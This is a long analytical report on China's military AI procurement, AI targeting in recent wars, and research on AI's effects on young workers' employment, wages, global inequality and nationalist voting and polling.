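China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) aims to fight "intelligentised" warfare, which it sees as the stage after "informatised" warfare. In the earlier stage, networks connect a country's forces. In the later stage, AI would help commanders decide faster than the enemy and would control large numbers of uncrewed weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the country would speed up work on uncrewed, intelligent combat.

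Purchase records give some idea of how far this has gone. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI contracts in PLA records from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CSET later counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, which had gone to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each. Many of the winners were young private companies rather than the large state arms makers. The state has evidently drawn commercial firms into defence work, and in 2018 CNAS thought China did this better than the United States. Buying through so many small contracts could also leave the PLA with systems that do not work together, the problem Maven was meant to solve.

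The PLA took up DeepSeek's models quickly. In October 2025, within a year of the company's breakthrough, Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned them. It also reported a claim by researchers in Xi'an that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same job would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Nobody outside China knows which of these tenders led to equipment that units use.

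CSET's Sam Bresnick reviewed articles by Chinese experts in military and technical journals and found them worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and systems that nobody could trust in combat. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat data to train or test AI. Its own newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation or make decisions. AI might help such officers, but they would also be the least able to tell when it was wrong. A series of purges, which reached Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, in January 2026, gives officers another reason to avoid responsibility and hide bad results.

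### What these wars indicate about the great powers

The United States has an advantage in experience because it has run Maven, an AI targeting system, through months of combat with tens of thousands of users, while China has had only exercises. Horowitz expected that a country could keep battle-management systems from its rivals for longer than image recognition, and nobody has yet shown that China has an equivalent of Maven. The Pentagon's public demonstrations can show China what such a system does, but not how to connect it to 179 sources of data.

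Iran was a poor test of whether that advantage would hold against China. Maven needs satellites, drones and communications, and Iran could do little to disrupt them. China has anti-satellite weapons and large forces for jamming and hacking, and it would probably attack Maven's data sources first. If it succeeded, a force that had cut its targeting staff from 2,000 people to 20 might struggle to go back to the old methods.

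Faster targeting also uses up weapons sooner. Suppose a country has 3,000 long-range missiles and fires one at each target. At 300 targets a day it runs out in ten days, and at 1,000 a day in three. The faster pace is worth having if the first three days decide the war. Otherwise, the country that can build more missiles has the advantage, even if the other side chooses targets faster.

Drones may favour China if numbers matter as much as they have in Ukraine. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the parts that both Russia and Ukraine use. But an FPV drone typically flies 10 or 20 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Such drones could help defenders on a Taiwanese beach but would be much less useful to a fleet crossing the strait or to American forces thousands of kilometres from home. China and the United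 States would both need larger and more expensive drones, which neither has yet used against an equal.

Most of this experience with military AI, including the innovations with the clearest results, came from armed forces that were already at war rather than from competition with China. The Pentagon began Maven to analyse video from its wars in the Middle East, and Ukraine and Russia built their drones to fight each other. Rivalry between the United States and China may explain why their governments now spend so much on military AI.

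## Data on jobs, wages and wealth

American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, but AI has not visibly raised overall unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the hiring slowdown is due to AI, because interest rates rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended around the time chatbots appeared. There is much less evidence on who receives the income from AI than on how it affects jobs.

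### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for over 26 million workers at American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how far a language model could take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

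Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

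The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because those already in them left or lost their jobs more often than before. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where people use Claude more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from years of practice, which new graduates lack.

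Other factors explain some of the gap. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
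| How many job adverts offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and graduates together | 8.0 points |

Only controlling for education makes a large difference. Graduate jobs may have become scarcer for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. In that case, the smaller figures are better estimates. But if AI mainly replaces the knowledge that degrees teach, holding education constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The 8.0-point gap is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

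The gap's starting point was also unstable. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and gained 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, and the end of that boom explains only 13 of them.

ADP's figures may exaggerate the national effect because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey figure's margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

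### Why other studies find little change

Danish data allow a more direct test because they identify which workers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, software development and teaching. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. It found no effect on pay or hours by December 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

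The chatbots did change how people worked. At workplaces that encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and trained staff, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85 percent of users spent the saved time on other tasks, so their employers still needed them for as many hours.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI declined in Denmark too, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is the best evidence that something other than AI was holding back hiring in 2023 and 2024. It is not conclusive, because the comparison misses any effect AI had on both kinds of workplace. A firm that has not adopted AI may put off hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or it may lose customers to a rival that uses AI. The data also end in 2024, when AI models were much weaker than they are now.

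American studies of firms that buy AI have a similar weakness. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites one in which employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI. The AI may have helped these firms grow, or growing firms may have been more likely to buy it. Among American businesses in general, only 5 percent told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

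Results on unemployment conflict. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In November, the Cleveland Fed published *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), which found instead that unemployment had risen more in more exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people who lost their jobs were taking longer to find new ones. One possible reason for the difference is that SIEPR ranked occupations with an index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

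Even if Kaymak is right, AI is not the main cause of the weak job market. The rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs has fallen since mid-2023, and Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated in *Aggregate or Structural?* that workers in occupations less exposed to AI accounted for about half of the fall. AI is unlikely to explain that half.

If AI is taking over entry-level work, new graduates should be among the first to suffer. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in the summer of 2026, when the first class to graduate after AI became common at work was looking for jobs. They found no unusual rise compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or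 young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the result.

Employment can fall sharply among young workers in exposed jobs while national totals barely change. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Young workers in those groups therefore held less than 6 percent of all jobs, so a shortfall of about a fifth in their employment is roughly 1 percent of total employment, even if none of those affected found other work. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and only a slight effect on national unemployment.

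Researchers studying the whole workforce would probably miss a change of that size. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, based on work with Yale's Budget Lab, found that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's October 2026 update still found no clear effect on employment.

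In November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent of the expected total. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without AI, but the researchers also pointed to higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

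The timing suggests that AI became important only after the hiring slowdown had begun. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline became notable only in 2024, by which time AI models and their use had advanced a lot. AI therefore probably explains part of the growing gap between young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs, but much less of the general weakness in hiring.

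These studies also capture losses more easily than gains. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that they concentrate on existing occupations because those have data.

### The 2018 prediction about age

In 2018 CNAS predicted that automation would hit the youngest American workers hardest, based on the sectors they worked in. Since the 1980s, pay had risen for Americans with degrees and fallen for those with a high school diploma or less. CNAS expected automation to make education even more valuable and hoped that education would protect young workers.

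The prediction about age has held up well. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points, while the rate for people aged 25 to 64 was largely stable, according to research described by CIO Dive. But the young people affected are not the ones CNAS expected. Its method could not distinguish a hospital's clerks from its nurses, because both work in the same sector. In the ADP data, young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, many of which are office jobs for graduates, and grew in less exposed occupations, where few workers have degrees.

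Education has protected young people less than CNAS hoped. Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says* describes Kaymak's earlier finding that before 2000, recent graduates spent less time unemployed than people with only a high school education, and that this advantage has since been disappearing. This trend began over twenty years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started it, though it may be adding to it.

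The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* shows that more schooling still goes with lower unemployment on average, and Fairlie and Wu found no sign that graduates had lost ground to other young people in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few graduates, workers as old as 30 did worse if their jobs were exposed to AI. Experience may therefore protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. But graduates may not find the entry-level jobs in which they would gain experience, which is now a more pressing problem than CNAS's concern about the entry-level jobs that pay for college.

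### Evidence from China

Youth unemployment is a sensitive subject in China. The official rate for 16- to 24-year-olds in cities reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, before AI could have had much effect. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months before replacing it with one that leaves out students.

Chinese researchers describe much the same pattern as American ones. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), the economist Zhang Dandan of Peking University said employers were cutting entry-level hiring but not laying off existing staff on a large scale. A report from ShanghaiTech University, described in Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition*, found pressure on jobs requiring one to three years' experience but forecast no systemic unemployment crisis in the long run.

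Recruitment figures are broadly consistent with this. *Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025) describes a study by Peking University and the recruitment site Zhaopin, which found that hiring shrank between 2022 and 2024 in the occupations most affected by language models. Editing and translation had an exposure score of 0.89, while human resources, administration, finance and law scored 0.68 as a group.

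But occupations more exposed to AI were already growing more slowly before chatbots arrived. PwC's *AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that Chinese job adverts had increased faster in less exposed occupations since 2018, and that growth had slowed at every level of exposure after 2022. A weak economy would produce at least the second pattern even without AI. Adverts are also weaker evidence than payrolls, because they miss much of China's large informal economy and employers do not fill every post they advertise.

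Demand for people who can build or use AI has soared. Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) reports that annual growth in AI job adverts on the recruitment site Boss Zhipin rose from 8.5 percent in 2023 to 74.1 percent in 2025. But in spring 2026, a careers adviser at a leading university in eastern China said that overall hiring and average salaries were lower than in the previous two years. Humanities students from less competitive universities were finding it exceptionally difficult to get work. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) uses 1.6 million Chinese job adverts to relate each city's demand for AI workers to wages there. Such research can show who benefits where AI companies are hiring, but it is less suited to finding people whom AI has displaced.

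### Who receives the gains

The evidence on pay is contradictory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found almost the reverse of the ADP results: real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023 in occupations that used AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no significant effect for top earners.

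The ADP sample excludes part-time staff, who do much of the low-paid service work. This is a more likely reason for the losses Edlich and Slok found at the bottom than the omission of bonuses, commissions and company shares from ADP's pay data, since these matter most to high earners. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment company, and their result needs confirmation from other data.

Even if they are right, the amounts are small for the country as a whole. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The total is about 0.1 percent of America's annual output of roughly $30 trillion. If all of it went to the owners of capital, the labour share would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody could detect such a change in the national figures, because the American labour share had already been falling since around 2000.

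AI can also reduce differences in performance between workers who keep their jobs. In a large call centre described by SIEPR, an AI assistant helped staff resolve 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and helped novices and less skilled workers resolve 30 percent more. The most skilled did not improve. This could make pay more equal within an occupation, but it could also lead employers to hire fewer novices.

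In theory, the largest gap in pay will be between the people who build AI and those it can replace. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, modelled an economy with these two groups and a third, including nurses and many managers, who don't build AI and can't be replaced by it. As AI improves in the model, the third group's pay rises in line with national income. Replaceable workers' pay falls, because no employer will pay them more than the price of AI that does the same work. The builders' pay rises faster than national income, because AI companies and other employers compete for them.

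The pay gap between builders and replaceable workers can grow quickly. If each group accounts for half the labour cost of producing AI, then while AI is still spreading, each doubling of its productivity multiplies the ratio of builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay by four, whatever the size of each group.

Jackson and Kanik also found that an AI monopoly would slow the displacement of workers. A single supplier would charge more for AI, so companies would adopt less of it and replaceable workers' pay would fall less, although the economy would produce less. The price war between AI developers, which both American and Chinese companies have joined, may therefore spread the benefits to customers while making the transition harder for workers. But the model leaves out machines and buildings, so it can't be used to predict how much income will go to owners of capital in general.

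The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of household-held shares, according to the Federal Reserve, so they receive most of the gains when AI companies rise in value. They also bear most of the losses, as they did when AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If household-held shares worth $100 lose $20, the richest 10% lose about $18 and everyone else loses about $2. Such a fall narrows the wealth gap in dollar terms but doesn't make displaced workers better off.

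Share prices are therefore poor evidence that AI companies have captured the income from AI. A high price means that investors expect large profits, and the autumn fall shows how quickly those expectations can change. The fall could still affect inequality. If weaker developers can no longer raise money, the remaining ones will face less competition and may be able to charge more. If the losses cause a recession, people who own no shares could lose their jobs.

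### Gaps between countries

AI affects rich countries first, because more of their people do office work. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent worldwide and 26 percent in low-income countries. Rich countries therefore have more jobs at risk, but also more work that AI can improve. In 2025, IMF researchers estimated that AI's boost to growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They thought better preparation and access in poor countries could reduce this gap but probably not close it.

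The United Nations Development Programme took the same concern further in its 2025 report *The Next Great Divergence*, warning that AI could reverse a long trend of poorer countries catching up. The title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. Both organisations were making projections, and so far no data show that AI has widened the income gap between countries.

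Compute is already distributed very unequally. Countries other than the United States and China have nearly four fifths of the world's population but have received only about 18 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022. The United States has roughly 75 times as much per person as those countries, and China has between two and three times as much. These figures exaggerate differences in the use of AI, because a company in Nairobi can rent a model that runs in Virginia. They better indicate who earns money from AI and who could cut off access to it.

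In "The AI Divide", published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy argues that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. Both powers want scarce chips for themselves, and other countries may have to choose a supplier based on its alliances rather than its prices.

The strongest counterargument is that good models are now cheap, and anyone can download some that are only a few months behind the best. A government or company in a poor country can build on one of these instead of spending billions of dollars to train its own. This is a good reason to doubt that most countries will be shut out of the technology, but a weaker reason to expect them to share in the profits from making it.

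Access alone may also not be enough. Imas found in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that people and places with existing advantages tend to use AI more. Some of the evidence comes from Claude users, so it misses people who rely on Chinese models. SIEPR reports that when researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant, the less skilled owners ended up with lower revenues and profits than similar owners without it. They tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their businesses, while stronger owners got more useful suggestions. In the call centre, by contrast, AI helped the least skilled most, perhaps because the workers' problems were more alike and the assistant was made for that job.

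Cheap AI could even hurt some poorer countries. India and the Philippines sell call-centre and office services to richer countries. Customers there can download the same models as Indian and Philippine firms, and could use them instead of buying these services.

### How much is due to rivalry

None of these employment studies measures the effect of international competition. To do so, researchers would need to compare two similar economies with equally good AI, only one of which had a great-power rival. They can sometimes study a sudden policy change instead. The most obvious candidate is the United States' restriction of chip exports to China in October 2022, but it came a month before ChatGPT appeared and seven months after American interest rates began to rise, so researchers can't separate its effect on employment from theirs.

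Denmark is not trying to lead the world in AI, yet employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell there too, so this can happen in a country whose government is not racing. Much of the pressure to automate comes from competition between companies, as in the layoff trap, and would exist without any foreign threat. But Danish firms use models from the countries that are racing, so the rivalry could still affect them by making those models better or cheaper sooner.

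The shortfall among young American workers in exposed jobs grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. If AI caused all of that growth, and rivalry had brought it forward by six months, then by a rough calculation rivalry would account for about two of the 19 points. Nobody knows how far rivalry has brought AI forward, and it may have slowed progress in China, where companies cannot buy the best chips.

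Rivalry has a clearer effect on inequality between countries, because governments decide who may buy advanced chips. China would almost certainly have more compute without American controls. Most other countries would still have little, since they lack the technology companies and the capital to build large data centres. Rivalry may even have helped those countries, because Chinese developers have a reason to give their models away if that wins them users from richer American competitors. These free models are the main reason to expect the gap in access to narrow.

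## Surveys, elections and experiments on public reactions

In Western Europe, regions that installed more industrial robots have voted more for nationalist parties, and in the United States such places swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. These results support CNAS's prediction that lost jobs would increase nationalism, although they concern industrial robots, not today's AI. In 2026 polling, a majority of American voters preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. Votes and polls provide only indirect evidence on whether such reactions make war more likely.

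### Robots and the radical right in Europe

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It estimated each region's exposure to robots from the industries the region had specialised in before robots became common. For example, if a fifth of a region's workers made cars and the country's carmakers added five robots for every 1,000 of their workers, the car industry would add one robot per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure.

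The study compared only regions that voted in the same country in the same year, which removes the effect of national events such as a recession or an unpopular government. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical region's distance from the average), radical-right parties gained 1.8 percentage points, nearly a third of their average share of 5.7 percent.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simple comparison of exposure and votes gives only about 0.8 points. Anelli and colleagues preferred the larger figure because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be happier with mainstream parties, so a simple comparison could hide part of the effect. They therefore predicted each country's robot purchases from those of the same industries in other countries, which local politics could hardly have influenced. Their reasoning is sound,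 but more than half of the estimated effect depends on it.

Regional results also can't show who changed their vote. Anelli and colleagues therefore used surveys of about 98,000 voters and estimated what job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. This method still counts a man as exposed to automation if he would once have worked in a car factory but now cleans a restaurant or is unemployed. One standard deviation more exposure made a person 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, or 1.3 points with a different measure of which jobs machines threaten. Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

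The team published a later version in 2021. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, it compared people a quarter of the way up the range of exposure to automation with people three quarters of the way up. The more exposed group was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, which averaged about 5 percent support. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that automation was one of many causes of the realignment.

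### Why the left did not gain

Workers whose jobs are vulnerable to automation want more help from the state. Thewissen and Rueda (2016), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 to study people in routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate. They reasoned that these workers would see redistribution as insurance against losing their income, and that those with higher incomes would value it more because they had more to lose. They found that vulnerability to automation affected people's views on redistribution more than the other occupational risks researchers usually stress.

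Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots increased support for the protectionist right and reduced it for the pro-trade left and the liberal right. Support for the protectionist left showed no clear change. Many of the voters who moved therefore chose parties that offered little redistribution, rather than the left-wing parties that should have gained.

Anelli and colleagues suggested several reasons. Governments had less money after the financial crisis, so promises of compensation became harder to believe. Mainstream parties of the left and right had also adopted similar economic policies, and automation had weakened the trade unions that used to connect factory workers with the left. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions is at least part of the reason, and in 2021 he was collecting data to test this.

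If these explanations are right, automation doesn't have to produce nationalism, because the result depends partly on which parties offer displaced workers something they believe in. Colantone pointed out that firms that install robots tend to be successful, so governments could in principle tax their gains to pay for redistribution. Governments can't tax such gains locally when a foreign factory puts a local one out of business.

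### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied a similar method to 722 local labour markets in the United States. They compared the growth in exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican vote share between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. An increase in exposure that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a swing to Trump that was about 0.29 standard deviations larger. The relationship held after they controlled for offshoring, import competition and the number of routine jobs.

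Frey and colleagues also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in those years. But Trump won each of those states by less than a percentage point, so anything that moved a few votes in his direction could have decided the election. They asked readers to interpret the calculation with care.

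Applying these results to AI is also risky. In the United States, robots mostly hurt factory workers without degrees, and men more than women. AI has so far mainly reduced the hiring of young people into office jobs, and many of those affected are graduates, whose politics tend to differ from those of factory workers. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* found that educated people who feel threatened by technology are more inclined towards right-wing populists, so a degree may not prevent this reaction. But that study relies on how vulnerable people feel, and someone who already distrusts social change may be more likely to feel threatened.

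New technology can also change the votes of people who benefit from it. Anelli and colleagues cite research on Britain in which educated workers in industries that used computers heavily became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. A shift to the right in a region adopting AI could therefore come partly from people whose pay is rising.

### Experiments on blame

CNAS thought politicians were turning anger over jobs lost to machines against foreigners. Votes for nationalist parties don't show what voters thought had destroyed the jobs, so testing this takes an experiment that changes only the cause given for the job losses.

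In online surveys for *Labor Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) described layoffs caused by new technology, a fall in demand, bad management or one of three kinds of outsourcing. They then asked whether the government should do nothing, give the workers money or restrict imports. Every cause except bad management raised support for restricting imports, even new technology, which a tariff would not stop.

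People also wanted more protection when jobs had gone to a developing country than when they had gone to a developed one. Clinton supporters who read about jobs lost to trade became as protectionist as Trump supporters who had not read about any layoffs. The desire for protection can therefore change quickly, and politicians may be able to create some of it by talking about foreign competition.

However, the experiment gave respondents only three choices, and restricting imports was the only one that might seem to save jobs. Someone who wanted the government to tax robots or forbid the layoffs might have chosen it and looked like someone who blamed foreigners. Many Americans do support controls on machines. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 poll in which 58 percent wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

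The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about automation. This did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for preparing workers for future disruption. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), this was true even when Zhang gave people evidence that machines were a much greater threat to jobs than immigration or trade.

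Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, offered a less irrational explanation than misplaced blame for why people worried about automation support such restrictions. She pointed to ten years of surveys in which Americans liked technology even though they worried that it would take jobs. She argued from a survey experiment that people who don't want to stop the technology try to protect workers by restricting foreigners instead. They may know that a machine took the job and still think that fewer immigrants would make it easier to find another.

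In the American National Election Studies, a large national survey, workers at greater risk of automation are more likely to oppose immigration and free trade agreements. The pattern remains after controlling for party and education. But these workers are not clearly more likely to want the government to discourage outsourcing, which would be unexpected if they blame foreigners for their insecurity.

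Public reactions to automation may hurt immigrants more than foreign governments. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose whom a company should lay off. They chose more immigrants when the reason was new labour-saving technology than when it was a general restructuring. This kind of hostility towards people at home could grow without increasing public support for a confrontation with China.

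Much less of this research concerns AI. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran an experiment with 6,000 people that varied several consequences at once, so respondents had to weigh them against each other. AI and globalisation could both lower prices and create jobs while eliminating existing ones, and Magistro and colleagues argue that people's attitudes to the two have common foundations. Such an experiment can help to show whether AI will provoke a backlash like the one against globalisation, but not whether people who lose jobs to AI turn against foreign countries.

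The bad-management result may be the best guide to how people will react to AI layoffs. Bad management was the only cause of job losses that made people want more money for the workers, and it did not make them want tariffs. When a company announces that it is replacing its junior staff with a chatbot, its decision is visible and the product has a well-known American owner. People may therefore react as they do to bad management and demand compensation from the company or the state. If they instead see the layoffs as the result of an impersonal change in technology, Di Tella and Rodrik's results suggest that more of them will want protection from imports.

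### Messages about an arms race

In June 2018, while CNAS and Dafoe were preparing their reports, the polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the survey to test whether a short text could change people's views on competition with China. All the respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning. Three of the four groups, each of about 500 people, then read one of these additional messages:

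- The nationalist message called for more investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that a race could cause catastrophic accidents, including nuclear escalation, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be a disaster for civilisation or be used for the good of the world.

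Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Message | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Agree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
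| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Among people with an opinion, the average answer about military AI fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. The nationalist message did not make people more willing to race.

Even this result is uncertain. The common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about accidents and nuclear escalation but had no such effect, so the difference must come from the quotation or from chance. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce gaps of up to six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed small effects. A single paragraph is also a weak substitute for years of speeches and news reports.

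About half of the respondents agreed with each policy, and some agreed with both. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which presents the same survey, 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military AI. On average, respondents saw a 48 percent chance that the two countries could cooperate to make AI safe and aligned with human values. At least in 2018, Americans had no settled view that AI was a contest one country had to win.

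### What people want in 2026

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but many do not feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent of little or no importance. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for staying ahead of China.

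That support weakens when people are asked to weigh leadership against safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. This is consistent with Pew's finding, because Pew's question mentioned no trade-off, so people who value safety more could still say that leading was important.

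In the Pew Research Center survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Half of graduates said the same, compared with 39 percent of people without a degree, a group that includes the factory workers whom robots have hurt most.

The age differences in Pew's survey fit poorly with CNAS's prediction. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, 26 percent thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead, compared with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over. AI seems to have reduced employment most among the young, while most people over 65 have retired. If losing work to AI made people want to beat China, one would expect the opposite pattern, although the age groups may differ for many other reasons.

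Young Americans are also the least hostile to trade with China. In May, American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank critical of free trade, asked 1,000 people about the close economic relationship the United States had built with China over 25 years. Overall, 59 percent thought it had been very good or more good than bad. Among Generation Z, the youngest group, 82 percent thought so, compared with 49 percent of baby boomers. The question was about trade rather than military rivalry, but Di Tella and Rodrik's results suggest that anger about lost jobs would show up in attitudes to trade.

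There is much less evidence from China. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious. About 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5 percent disagreed. These students have unusually good prospects, and they may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Their optimism doesn't show that they want a race, since people can expect AI to be useful without caring which country builds it first. The opinions of Chinese workers displaced by AI would be more relevant.

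### The 2026 midterms and the argument about China

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. That result alone is poor evidence of a revolt against AI, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and people vote on many issues at once.

Politicians who oppose strict rules often say that regulation would let China win. Swartz reports that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", have all argued that the United States could lose its technological lead because of regulation. Most voters in the Change Research poll still wanted stricter rules, but a poll in April can't show whether they voted for that reason in November.

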